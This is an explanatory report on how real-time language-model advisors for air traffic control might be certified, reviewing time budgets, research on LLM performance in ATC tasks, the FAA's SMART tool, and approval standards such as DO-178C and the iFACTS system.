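# Certifying language model advisors for time-critical, safety-critical operations

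## What is a real-time language model advisor, and what does it mean to certify one?

A real-time language model advisor is software that reads a developing situation and suggests, in words, what the person in charge should do next. That person might be an air traffic controller with two aircraft converging, a pilot with a failing engine, or an anaesthetist whose patient's blood pressure is dropping. The person still makes the decision, but the advice is sometimes wrong and they may have only seconds to find that out. Certifying such an advisor, loosely speaking, means accepting on stated evidence that people may use it in this kind of work. Air traffic control provides an unusually long record to learn from, because controllers have worked with automatic warnings for decades and regulators have formal procedures for approving them.

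### The basic terms

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least a set distance apart. Trainees at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic services, learn a minimum of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). When two aircraft come closer than the required minimum, it is called a loss of separation, though they are usually still well short of colliding. Controllers prevent this by working in a control loop, in which they observe the traffic, decide what to do, give an instruction, watch the result, and repeat.

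Software can enter that loop by issuing an alert or an advisory. An alert, such as two aircraft symbols starting to flash, signals that a hazard may be developing but doesn't recommend an action. An advisory recommends an action, such as "turn left heading 270", that a human may accept, change or reject. The controller has to find an answer after an alert but judge a proposed one after an advisory, which is a different skill.

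A false alarm is an alert or advisory that appears when no action was needed. A miss is a hazard for which no alert or advisory appeared. An advisory, unlike an alert, can also respond to a real hazard with the wrong action, such as a turn that takes one aircraft clear of a second and into the path of a third. Counting only false alarms and misses would omit these errors.

A deterministic tool follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input. One example is a conflict alert that projects each aircraft's path forward and compares the predicted gap with a set minimum. A probabilistic tool uses logic that weighs uncertain outcomes or that developers derived from data, and its output may or may not vary for the same input. A congestion forecast learned from past traffic is therefore probabilistic even if it is perfectly repeatable. Because engineers cannot check learned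 behaviour by reading a written rule, they have to rely more on testing to show that it is right.

A language model is an extreme case of learned behaviour. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers fit to enormous amounts of text so that it predicts the next word fragment. To produce an answer, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same description of traffic can produce "turn left" on one run and "descend" on the next. Developers can remove the random draw by always taking the most likely fragment, but tiny numerical differences in the computation can still change the result when two fragments are almost equally likely. Further training makes the answers more useful and more often correct, but nothing in the basic procedure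 checks a sentence against the actual traffic before it appears, and a wrong heading is worded as confidently as a right one.

### Ninety seconds

The time budget is the time between the arrival of advice and the last moment at which acting still prevents harm. For example, in COOPANS, an air traffic management system used in Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Austria and Croatia, the short-term conflict alert gives a 90-second warning. If the controller has not acted suitably by the end of it, there is a significant risk of collision. *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers’ Response* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016) reports this figure but does not divide it into steps. The division below is an illustration for one turn instruction to one aircraft flying at 250 knots, and its allowances are round assumptions, not measurements.

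| Step | Seconds | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert and finding the two aircraft | 5 | 5 |
| Reading their heights, headings and speeds | 10 | 15 |
| Checking a possible turn against other traffic | 10 | 25 |
| Left over for advice | 20 | 45 |
| Speaking the instruction | 5 | 50 |
| The pilot's readback | 5 | 55 |
| The pilot's reaction, the turn, and flight on the new heading | 35 | 90 |

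The last row depends more on physics than on anyone's skill. An aircraft's rate of turn is *g* tan *φ* / *V*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *φ* the bank angle and *V* the speed. At 250 knots (129 metres per second) and 25 degrees of bank, this is about 2 degrees per second, so a 30-degree turn takes 15 seconds. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and the aircraft flies the new heading for 15 seconds after the turn, it ends up roughly 0.8 nautical miles to the side of its old path. The COOPANS alert in the approach sector that Kearney and colleagues describe protects a minimum separation of 3 miles or 1,000 feet. A shift of 0.8 miles could restore that minimum for two aircraft that would otherwise pass 2.5 miles apart. If they were heading straight at each other, it would prevent a collision but still leave them closer than the minimum. A height change might work better, since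 an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute covers 1,000 feet in half a minute.

On these allowances, the controller must start speaking by second 45. An advisory that appears 10 seconds after the alert has a time budget of 35 seconds, and one that appears after 30 seconds has 15. Within that time, the controller must finish reading the traffic, read the advice, compare the two and, if the advice is wrong, return to their own plan. Because a language model produces text piece by piece, adding three sentences of explanation may make an advisory easier to check but also leave less time to check it.

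Good advice saves time if the controller skips the reading and checking steps in the table and repeats the advisory over the radio. This frees another 20 seconds, but it removes the time in which the controller would have noticed a wrong turn.

The spare time is also easily lost. If a readback is garbled, repeating the instruction takes another 10 seconds. An aircraft that turns or climbs unexpectedly near another may leave less than 90 seconds to begin with. Noticing the problem takes time too. COOPANS uses the same four beeps for a conflict, an aircraft that is too low and an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace, and Kearney and colleagues warn that a controller may misjudge which alert is sounding, or just silence it. They cite a 2006 review by US accident investigators of collisions and flights into terrain in which controllers failed to give crews timely advice even though the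 ground system had given an alert.

Their own experiment tested that first step. Seventy-seven qualified Irish controllers heard either the standard beeps or a version with a spoken word in the middle ("conflict", "altitude" or "airspace"), and marked the aircraft responsible on a radar picture showing 18 aircraft. The spoken word significantly shortened the response to conflict and airspace alerts, and for those two alerts experienced controllers were not significantly faster than novices. The improvement is believable and inexpensive. But the controllers were looking at a still picture and waiting for a sound, which is easier than working a shift. The result also covers only the top of the table, not choosing or delivering a resolution.

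Controllers do most separation work well before any alert. Carvell and colleagues describe how NATS teaches controllers to issue instructions that should keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. The same technique is worth applying to advisories, because a recommendation that works only if the controller remembers to follow it up a minute later is worse than its immediate effect suggests. Since most separation work happens early, an advisor could also offer help several minutes ahead, when there is more time and a mistake is easier to catch, although the hazard is then less certain and unnecessary advice more likely.

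### Equipment, operation and user

In ordinary speech, "certification" can mean any of several decisions that aviation treats separately. Certifying equipment means that an authority accepts a product as meeting its specification and safety requirements. The authority demands more when the worst effect of a failure would be more severe. Approving operational use means accepting that a particular organisation may run the product in particular airspace, with stated procedures, staffing, training and a fallback for when it stops working. Licensing applies to individual people. A sound product can still fail at the operational stage, for instance because a control centre's radar data arrive too slowly for it, or because nobody has taught the staff when to ignore it.

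Licensing has the most developed tests of judgement. The first course for en route controllers at NATS lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises, which instructors grade on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. British law sets the underlying requirements. Carvell and colleagues adapted this course to test software. A program controls simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers have not seen, instructors write a report on each exercise, and a certified assessor decides whether performance in each area is satisfactory. The researchers excluded communication and human factors. They tested a rule-based program and one that searches for the best set of flight paths, neither of which was a language model.

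Passing such an exam is better evidence than a score on an academic puzzle, because working instructors judge the whole performance against the standard they apply to trainees, but it is not enough to license a language model. For humans, the exam relies on an unwritten assumption that a trainee who handles 30 exercises sensibly will probably handle the next one sensibly too. Instructors can assume this because they know how people fail, but they have no comparable experience with language models. Even for human trainees, the course is an early stage on the way to a licence, and the licence does not certify the radar, the radio or the alert.

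Certification of a language model advisor must address all three levels: the product, the operation and the user. The product includes the model, its developers' instructions and the data it receives, so replacing the model with a newer version changes the product even if the screen looks identical. The operational case must specify the traffic, the display and the time allowed, in seconds. The user needs training to reject advice as well as follow it.

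### AI advice in service in late 2026

In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues wrote that no system in use automates air traffic controllers' decisions, and that existing tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. They name ARGOS as the closest to doing so. It is a prototype from Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, that uses hand-made problem-solving rules and is not yet in operation.

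The second part of the NATS researchers' statement is too broad. Arrival managers, which busy airports have used for decades, compute a landing order and a target time for each aircraft and show the controller how much time each one should lose or gain. Some also suggest speeds. These are advisories, but they only cover the order and spacing of arrivals, and the controller still works out how to keep each aircraft clear of the others on the way. The researchers' claim is much more accurate if it is limited to decisions about conflicts between aircraft.

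The most prominent newcomer since then, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), also gives recommendations, but to a different audience. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, announced a contract for the tool with the software company Air Space Intelligence on 22 June 2026. The agency began limited use around Washington's three main airports on 21 September and announced on 10 November that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 US en route centers (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*).

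SMART is for planning much further ahead than the 90 seconds of warning a COOPANS conflict alert gives. The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), states the aim of dealing with delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance". At the launch, Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, described staff considering schedule and route changes hours or days ahead, and even one hour is forty times the COOPANS warning. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, adds that forecasts and recommendations keep updating through the day, so planning continues after the first departure.

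SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity and which flights could take another route. Air Space Intelligence had already built a similar tool, Flyways, which Alaska Airlines has used since 2021. Rose (2026) reported in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* that Flyways suggests routes and Alaska's dispatchers decide which to use.

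People also make the decisions in the FAA's version. Pope describes specialists in Washington who review the data and send recommendations to the national command center in Virginia. The center passes them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. "Humans will separate airplanes," Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, said in April, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. Several people therefore have time to catch a poor recommendation, but one they missed could still do harm indirectly, by steering more traffic into a sector than its controllers can comfortably handle.

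Critics have objected mainly to missing evidence. On launch day, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for the tool to be suspended. By 2 October, a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). He still joined more than two dozen lawmakers in asking for a pause. In their letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports for a tool built under a 12-year, $875 million contract. They also relayed accounts that frontline staff had learned of the rollout only days ahead, or not at all. They asked for a reply by 19 October, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026).

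Pope notes that the FAA's November update did not address the questions about testing and training. The FAA did report that 180 flights were rerouted in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures measure efficiency, but a safety case would need other data, such as how often managers rejected a recommendation and why, and how the extra traffic affected workload in the sectors that received it.

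Nothing in the FAA's public descriptions indicates that SMART uses a language model. The agency calls it AI, but the legal definition in the FAA's *N 1370.51 Generative AI Tools and Services* covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, including an ordinary statistical forecast. Shepardson's report uses the term "predictive analytics", and Rose writes that Flyways processes traffic, wind and weather data. SMART could still include a language model, perhaps to word a summary, but on the public evidence it is a probabilistic planning tool. Its record will therefore be of little help in judging language model advice to a controller during an alert.

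In April 2026, an FAA spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the agency was beginning to use language models, along with other machine learning, to scan incident reports and other data for risks at airports that handle both airplanes and helicopters. An analyst who doubts one of those findings can read the reports.

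## How reliably do language models perform air traffic control tasks?

To help during a conflict, a language model has to understand what pilots and controllers have said, work out where the aircraft are going, choose an instruction that keeps them apart and word it correctly, all in a few seconds. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, on transcripts and in simulators, without giving a model's advice to a working controller. Models imitate controllers' phrasing much more reliably than they choose the instruction a controller would give. They do best when a simulator gives them exact positions and lets them correct a first attempt.

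### Understanding radio calls

An advisor must first understand a clearance correctly, or its advice will be for the wrong situation. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested this understanding in eleven models, using 1,000 transmissions from ground control at Singapore Changi Airport, where controllers direct aircraft between the gates and the runways. The models read a written transcript of one transmission at a time and had to identify the speaker, the type of action, such as "taxi" or "hold", and details such as the taxiway, the runway and the callsign (the aircraft's name on the radio). They had no worked examples or special training.

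An ordinary accuracy score would treat a missed greeting like a missed runway. To avoid this, Chang and colleagues asked five licensed tower controllers from Beijing to rate how much safety suffers when a listener misses or misunderstands each type of detail. The average ratings run from 1.00 for a callsign and 0.95 for a runway down to 0.30 for a radio frequency and 0.05 for a greeting. The researchers also sorted actions into high, medium and low risk and listed the critical details of each. The risk score for one transmission, where higher is better, is

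*r* × (weight of the critical details the model got right) / (weight of all the critical details)

If the model identified the action correctly, *r* is 1. Otherwise, *r* is 0.8 for a low-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0 for a high-risk one. A stricter version gives 1 if the action and every critical detail are right, and 0 otherwise.

The invented instruction "Singapore 12, give way to the Airbus on your left" calls for a high-risk action, giving way. It has two critical details, the callsign (weight 1.00) and the other vehicle (weight 0.65), so the full weight is 1.65.

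| Model's reading | Calculation | Risk score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1.65 / 1.65 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Wrong aircraft to give way to | 1.00 / 1.65 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Wrong callsign | 0.65 / 1.65 | 0.39 | 0 |
| "Taxi" in place of "give way" | 0 × 1.65 / 1.65 | 0.00 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best average risk score, 0.69. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was close behind at 0.68 and had by far the best strict score, 0.42. The other ten models had strict scores between 0.09 and 0.26. Even when reading clean text, GPT-5.1 got everything important right in fewer than half of the transmissions.

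The risk score improves on plain accuracy, but it is still too lenient on some dangerous errors. A model that tells the pilot to give way to the wrong aircraft still gets 61% of the marks. The weights also apply only within a transmission, and the final average counts every transmission equally. Under the published weights, a model loses more for getting the callsign wrong in a greeting (0.80 of a mark) than in the give-way instruction (0.61). The strict score avoids partial credit, but it fails a model for missing the controller's name in a greeting. The strict score on the 480 high-risk transmissions alone would be more useful for certification.

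The leading models usually got callsigns and frequencies right, often more than 94% of the time. Runways were much harder, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models identified fewer than about one in five. Runway errors are dangerous because an aircraft that enters the wrong runway can meet another one taking off. However, only 68 of the 4,779 labelled details were runways, so the runway percentages are rough. Some errors may also be disagreements about labels. In "hold short of runway 20 left", the runway is also the boundary that the pilot must not cross, so a model can interpret the instruction correctly but be marked wrong for choosing the other label. The models were also given each transmission alone, whereas a working advisor would have the earlier conversation.

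The test is much harder when the model has to rely on speech recognition. Chang and colleagues used five general-purpose speech recognition programs to transcribe the recordings for GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. Its risk score fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to at most 0.07, and its strict score fell from 0.16 to zero. With four of the five programs, it still identified the type of action about as well as before, but it was worse at identifying which aircraft should do what, and where. A recogniser trained on controllers' speech, combined with a stronger model, would probably do better. Even so, a score from clean transcripts should not be used to describe the performance of a system that listens to the radio.

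### Choosing what to say

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had language models play the controller in a real radio conversation. They transcribed the 36 radio exchanges from a small Cessna's sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. The model answered each of the pilot's calls in turn, but its answers did not change the pilot's later calls.

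The researchers tested nine models with five prompts (the instructions a model receives before it starts), which ranged from a few lines about the controller's role to a detailed script. They tried each prompt with and without the full transcript of a different flight as a worked example. The conversation history contained either the model's own earlier replies or those of the real controllers. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 540 conversations. They compared the replies with the real controllers' using ROUGE-L, a standard similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards the same words in the same order. GPT-5.5 then graded a selection on seven criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

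The models scored about 4.1 for both callsigns and brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness, which measures whether the reply was the right response to the call. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness. GPT-5.5 graded only the 25 replies closest to the real ones in each set-up, so typical replies were probably worse.

A human expert regraded 180 replies and gave them 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5, but also scored correctness lowest of the seven criteria. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, and some of the higher grades are hard to defend. For example, the expert gave full marks to a reply that told the pilot about traffic approaching a runway, which the model had made up.

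The models lacked the information needed to give some of the correct replies. For instance, the real controllers warned the pilot about a helicopter a mile ahead, but the models had no radar data showing it. The lack of radar data excuses the models for omitting a warning, but not for inventing one. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that better prompts would bring little further improvement and that models need live data on traffic, weather and airspace.

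The worked example raised similarity for eight of the nine models, by 0.016 on average, but had no clear effect on GPT-5.5's overall grades. A transcript of another flight can show a model how controllers phrase things, but not what the current pilot needs. Examples can also mislead a model. When the Cessna's pilot, still in the air, announced a final landing, one model replied "taxi to the run-up via zulu", an instruction for an aircraft on the ground before take-off. The model may have copied this phrase from the worked example, which also contains it.

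Adding instructions lowered the similarity scores. The three lightest prompts all scored about 0.24 when the models had the worked example and saw their own replies. A prompt with strict rules scored 0.22. The full script scored only 0.16, even though it listed pilot calls with the required answer to each, and many of those calls closely match the ones in the test flight.

Ghazanfari and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which the script made models too ready to answer "Roger", and each "Roger" in the conversation history made another more likely. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controllers' words, similarity under the script rose from 0.16 to 0.22 and improved for all nine models. Under the lightest prompt, the same change made no difference.

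The script was also partly to blame. In the main illustration of the loop, the pilot of a Cessna confirmed staying at or below 1,400 feet. The real controller then ended radar service and sent the plane to the next tower, but the model said only "Roger". The script required "Roger" as the answer to exactly that call, so a model could respond correctly only by disobeying the script. An extra rule in a prompt can be wrong like any other software, and anyone who adds one to fix a fault should repeat the tests that the advisor had already passed.

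Accumulated errors are less of a threat to an advisor than to an automatic controller, because the advisor's history contains what the human controller actually said, and the advisor's mistakes enter it only if the controller repeats them. However, using the real history lowered the grade for not making things up from 2.9 to 2.4, because the real controllers often mentioned air pressure and wind, and the models began to do the same with invented numbers.

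### Noticing and resolving conflicts

At airports without a control tower, pilots announce their own positions on a shared frequency. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 94 scenarios of this kind, written for one Californian airport. The models had to label each scenario as safe or dangerous from the radio transcript and a weather report. The results below are for each model's best set-up, with the published percentages converted to counts.

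| Model | Dangers missed (of 63) | False alarms (of 31 safe scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 caught every danger but raised false alarms in almost a third of the safe scenarios. The prompt encouraged caution by telling models to answer "danger" if there was any reason to warn the pilots. The figures also favour the models, because the researchers chose each model's best set-up out of six using the same scenarios that they report. With a poor set-up, a model could miss almost every danger. Mistral-7B's published scores imply that it caught only 3 of 63 dangers when it was given six worked examples and asked to reason step by step.

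The study concerns post-flight safety reviews, so the models read complete transcripts. In the sample transcript Darrell and colleagues print, a pilot reports a near miss over the radio. A live advisor would have to recognise the danger about half a minute earlier, with only half of the conversation to go on.

*Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuškevičius and Sun, 2024), an early experiment in resolving conflicts between aircraft, connected GPT-4o to BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. The model could request each aircraft's position, speed and heading, check how close a pair would come, issue commands and check the result. In each of the 120 scenarios, two, three or four aircraft would collide if nobody acted. With access to a library of notes from earlier conflicts, GPT-4o resolved 119 scenarios and let two aircraft come too close in the other. Three other set-ups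 with the same model, one without the library and two that divided the work among several copies of the model, each had four collisions.

The 119 needs some qualification. The library contained notes on 110 conflicts "out of a possible 120", which suggests that the notes came from the test scenarios. If so, the result partly measures how well the model could look up an answer. Andriuškevičius and Sun later improved the instructions and resolved most of the failed cases, but they reran only those cases, so they might have missed new failures in cases that had worked before. Their scoring also used the final outcome, so a model could issue a useless turn, detect that the conflict remained, and still succeed with a descent. A controller with only seconds to act may have time for just one suggestion, so an approval test should score the first.

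Some of the failures were basic. For example, a version that used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, proposed a vertical gap of 500 feet, with the explanation that this was more than the required 2,000 feet.

Success also depends on the type of manoeuvre. In *ChatATC*, Abdulhak, Govindjee and colleagues (2024) put two aircraft on crossing paths at the same altitude and speed in BlueSky and ran the same conflict 50 times for each kind of instruction. Their model kept the aircraft apart in all 50 runs when it could change only altitude, in 33 when it could change only speed and in 30 when it could change only heading. They suggest that altitude is easiest because the model can check the gap by subtraction. For a turn, it has to work out where two moving aircraft will be. Controllers often need turns, for example when there is other traffic above and below.

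In *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they asked 41 models to predict the next position and attitude of light aircraft from recorded flight data. In a closer comparison, the language models' average error was 11 to 14 on the benchmark's scale, against 7 for a conventional forecasting program. The gap was widest in climbs and approaches, where height, speed and configuration change together. One model followed the answer format perfectly, but fewer than 1% of its values were valid.

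Wu and colleagues recommend leaving the physics to specialised software and using the language model to interpret instructions. This seems right, and the GPT-4o experiment partly divided the work this way, since the simulator calculated how close the aircraft would come to each other. But as conventional software solves more of the problem, a language model can add less beyond the wording, and the new risks become harder to justify.

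More training may improve reliability. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) reports fewer near mid-air collisions between simulated small drones after the researchers trained the models on examples of good decisions. The drones carried out the models' commands directly, without a controller or pilot in between.

Other researchers have used language models for traffic planning rather than for conflicts between aircraft. For *CHATATC*, Abdulhak, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model on more than 80,000 records of ground delay programs, in which traffic managers hold flights at their departure airports because the destination can't accept them all. The model could report the arrival rate, duration and cause of past programs, but it made mistakes when asked which program had the longest delay, a question an ordinary database answers exactly. The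 researchers restricted the tool to planning that is not safety-critical because its answers could be false and were hard to check or explain.

Max Li, who leads the project, told Button, a reporter for *Aerospace America*, that a later version might offer a traffic manager three or four ideas, two of which could be "completely unhelpful". That is acceptable for someone planning tomorrow's traffic, but a controller with 35 seconds to act would be better off with no list.

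### Seconds per answer

In the Changi test, the average time per transmission ranged from 3.4 seconds for GPT-4o-mini to 20 seconds for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem in text before answering. The illustrative timeline for a 90-second conflict warning left 20 seconds for advice, so the slowest model would have used all of that time interpreting one radio call. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 had almost the same risk score, though Gemini took 16 seconds per transmission and GPT-5.1 took 4.

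The models in the Bay Area experiment were much quicker, with median times between 0.26 and 1.74 seconds. They only had to write a sentence or two, while the Changi test required a completed form. A model that requests data, issues a command and checks the result goes through several such steps for one piece of advice.

Hardware can matter more than the choice of model. Andriuškevičius and Sun ran Llama 3 on a commercial service that processed about 38,500 input tokens (words or word fragments) per second and on a university computing cluster that processed about 10. A description of a four-aircraft conflict could be 8,000 tokens long, which would take a fifth of a second to process on the service and more than ten minutes on the cluster. The computers that run the model are therefore part of what an authority approves.

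Averages and medians are also the wrong statistics for judging response time. If an advisor usually answers in 4 seconds but occasionally takes 40, the average may look acceptable even though the slow answers arrive too late to use. A requirement should state a deadline and the share of answers that must meet it, measured when traffic is heavy and many controllers are using the system at once.

### How far newer models change the picture

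As of December 2026, more capable models have succeeded all those tested in these experiments. GPT-4o, which produced the 119 out of 120 result, dates from 2024. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, the leaders at Changi, are about a year old, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have also been surpassed. None of the experiments includes the strongest public models, which are now Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. These models would probably do better on most of the tasks, so the old scores are weak evidence about what a new advisor could achieve. But an applicant can't claim credit for the improvement until someone has measured it.

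The best evidence of a trend in aviation comes from *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), which tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions, mostly about airport ground operations and regulations. GPT-5.5 had the best score in June 2026, 82.7%, compared with 77.0% for GPT-5.1. Chance could account for a good part of that difference because there were only 300 questions. Aviation professionals who answered some of the questions at a conference got about 95% right, but this was an informal quiz with few participants.

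Two of the questions that every model failed had wrong answers in the key. After Brooker and Hughes corrected the key, all but one of the models got them right. They suspect that a few other answers in the key are also wrong. Such errors matter more as models improve, because they may account for a growing share of the remaining "failures". The questions test knowledge of published rules and deliberately leave out safety-critical work, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can give good advice during a conflict between aircraft.

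### Consistency and guessing

A model can have steady average scores and still give different answers to the same question. In the Bay Area experiment, average similarity barely changed between the three runs of each set-up. But when Abdulhak and colleagues repeated the same conflict 50 times with heading changes, the model succeeded in 30 runs and failed in 20, so the result of a single test would have depended largely on chance.

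Even small error rates add up over repeated answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. Controllers would meet the same conflict with different callsigns, speeds and wording, so an approval test should vary these details and count a scenario as passed only if the model handles every variation correctly.

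How a model responds when it can't answer reliably also matters. Brooker and Hughes scored only the share of correct answers, so guessing didn't lower a model's score. They also warn that models often express more confidence than their accuracy justifies, which makes guesses hard to recognise. Giving no advice is often safer than guessing, because the controller still has their own plan and doesn't have to spend seconds rejecting a bad one. But a model that never answered would have a guessing rate of zero, so an applicant should report both how often the advisor gives advice and how often that advice is wrong.

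## How are existing warning and advisory tools approved?

Aviation authorities approve warning and advisory tools mostly on two kinds of evidence. For a deterministic tool, developers show that the software meets a written specification. For a probabilistic tool, they also run it through huge numbers of simulated dangerous situations and count the failures.

### From hazards to lines of code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe wrote together. EUROCAE calls it ED-12C. A related standard, DO-278A (ED-109A), covers ground systems, including air traffic control. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way of meeting the agency's rules, so an applicant with an unusual product can propose another. An applicant who chooses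 DO-178C must follow it in full.

Approval begins with a hazard assessment, in which engineers list the ways each function could fail and the worst effect of each failure. For a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft, a blank screen and incorrect information are separate hazards. Controllers notice a blank screen at once and go back to the radar picture. A screen that shows ten miles between two aircraft that will pass two miles apart is more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to check it.

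The worst effect determines the severity class, which in turn determines the assurance level, a grade that fixes how rigorously developers must build and check the software. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists these requirements for the top three levels of DO-178C:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check |
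|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |

The rates are per flight hour. Level D, for failures with minor effects, has far fewer objectives, and level E has none. DO-278A uses a similar six-level scale, from AL1 down to AL6.

The failure rates are targets for the whole system, and meeting all 71 objectives doesn't demonstrate a software failure rate of one in a billion. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) connects the objectives to the failure rate through the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it contains no faults. If thorough checking makes perfection very likely, it is also very likely that the program will never fail, however long it runs. A language model is known to make mistakes, so this argument doesn't apply to it, and someone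 has to measure how often it makes them.

Once they have the level, engineers write requirements for what the software should do and refine them until they are detailed enough to program from. Every requirement must be traceable to code and to a test, and every piece of code must be traceable to a requirement. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, then measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. Code that no test ran may indicate a missing requirement or an unintended function.

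The coverage rule gets stricter from level C to level A. Suppose a program must give an alert if the predicted gap between two aircraft is below 5 miles and they are less than 15 minutes from their closest approach. At level C, every statement must run at least once, so one test that triggers the alert is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the alert stays off. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three cases: 4 miles and 10 minutes (alert), 6 miles and 10 minutes (no alert), and 4 miles and 20 minutes (no alert). These tests check the program against its specification, so all three would still pass if the specified 5 miles should have been 7.

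Configuration control ties this evidence to one exact product. Developers label every version of the requirements, code and tests so they can always identify what the authority approved. The FAA expects developers to complete a change impact analysis before they modify approved software. This analysis identifies the changes, what they affect and which checks to repeat.

DO-178C doesn't explain why meeting this combination of objectives should make software safe enough. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the FAA, reconstructs the missing argument. It reports that the committee agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the reasons for them, and even less on why a given objective applied to a given software level. This makes it difficult to replace an objective that a new technology can't meet, because it is unclear what a substitute would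 have to achieve.

### iFACTS

iFACTS is one of the best-documented tools with fixed rules. NATS controllers have used it for all en route sectors at the London Area Control Centre since December 2011. It predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead, plotting them on a chart of the expected gap between aircraft against time. The controller decides how to resolve each conflict.

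Roderick Chapman worked for Altran UK, which developed the software. His paper *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS* describes the specification and the code but not the assurance level, so the hazards above only illustrate what an assessment might have considered.

The team wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation built on sets and logic, with a commentary in English. It would fill more than 4,000 pages if printed. An English requirement to "warn of aircraft that will be too close" leaves unclear whether exactly 5 miles is too close, or what to do if the radar loses one of the aircraft. According to Chapman, writing in Z exposed ambiguities, contradictions and gaps, especially assumptions that nobody knew they were making. Controllers also took a three-day course in reading Z so that they could review the specification, which Chapman considers essential.

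Up to 130 people worked on iFACTS, which contains about 250,000 declarations and statements. They wrote most of it in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language that software tools can analyse mathematically. Wherever the program might fail while running, for example by dividing by zero, the tools produce a small theorem that, if true, rules out the failure. iFACTS had 152,927 of these theorems. The tools proved 151,026 automatically and another 1,701 using rules that engineers supplied. Engineers reviewed the remaining 200. Programmers had to clear every theorem before adding their code to the shared version.

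"Formally verified" can suggest more than the iFACTS proofs show. In a mailing-list post, Chapman (2015, *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*) summarised the result as showing that the software is "type safe", meaning that it won't crash or behave in undefined ways. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard and colleagues, 2019) divides SPARK projects into five levels. The middle level, Silver, requires proof that a program has no run-time errors, and the highest, Platinum, requires proof that it does everything in its specification. The iFACTS proofs are at the Silver level, which is Altran's usual target even for its most critical software. The team therefore relied mainly on tests and review to check that iFACTS calculates what the Z specification describes. Dross and colleagues point out that tests can never cover every state of a realistically large program.

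### Correct software can make wrong predictions

Even a Platinum proof would not show that the program's predictions are accurate. Suppose the specification requires the program to use the forecast wind, and one aircraft meets a headwind 10 knots stronger than forecast. After 10 minutes it is 1.7 nautical miles behind its predicted position. A predicted gap of 6 miles might be only 4.3, and the controller would get no warning. A different wind error could cause a false alarm. In both cases the program did the calculation the specification described, so no test against the specification would fail.

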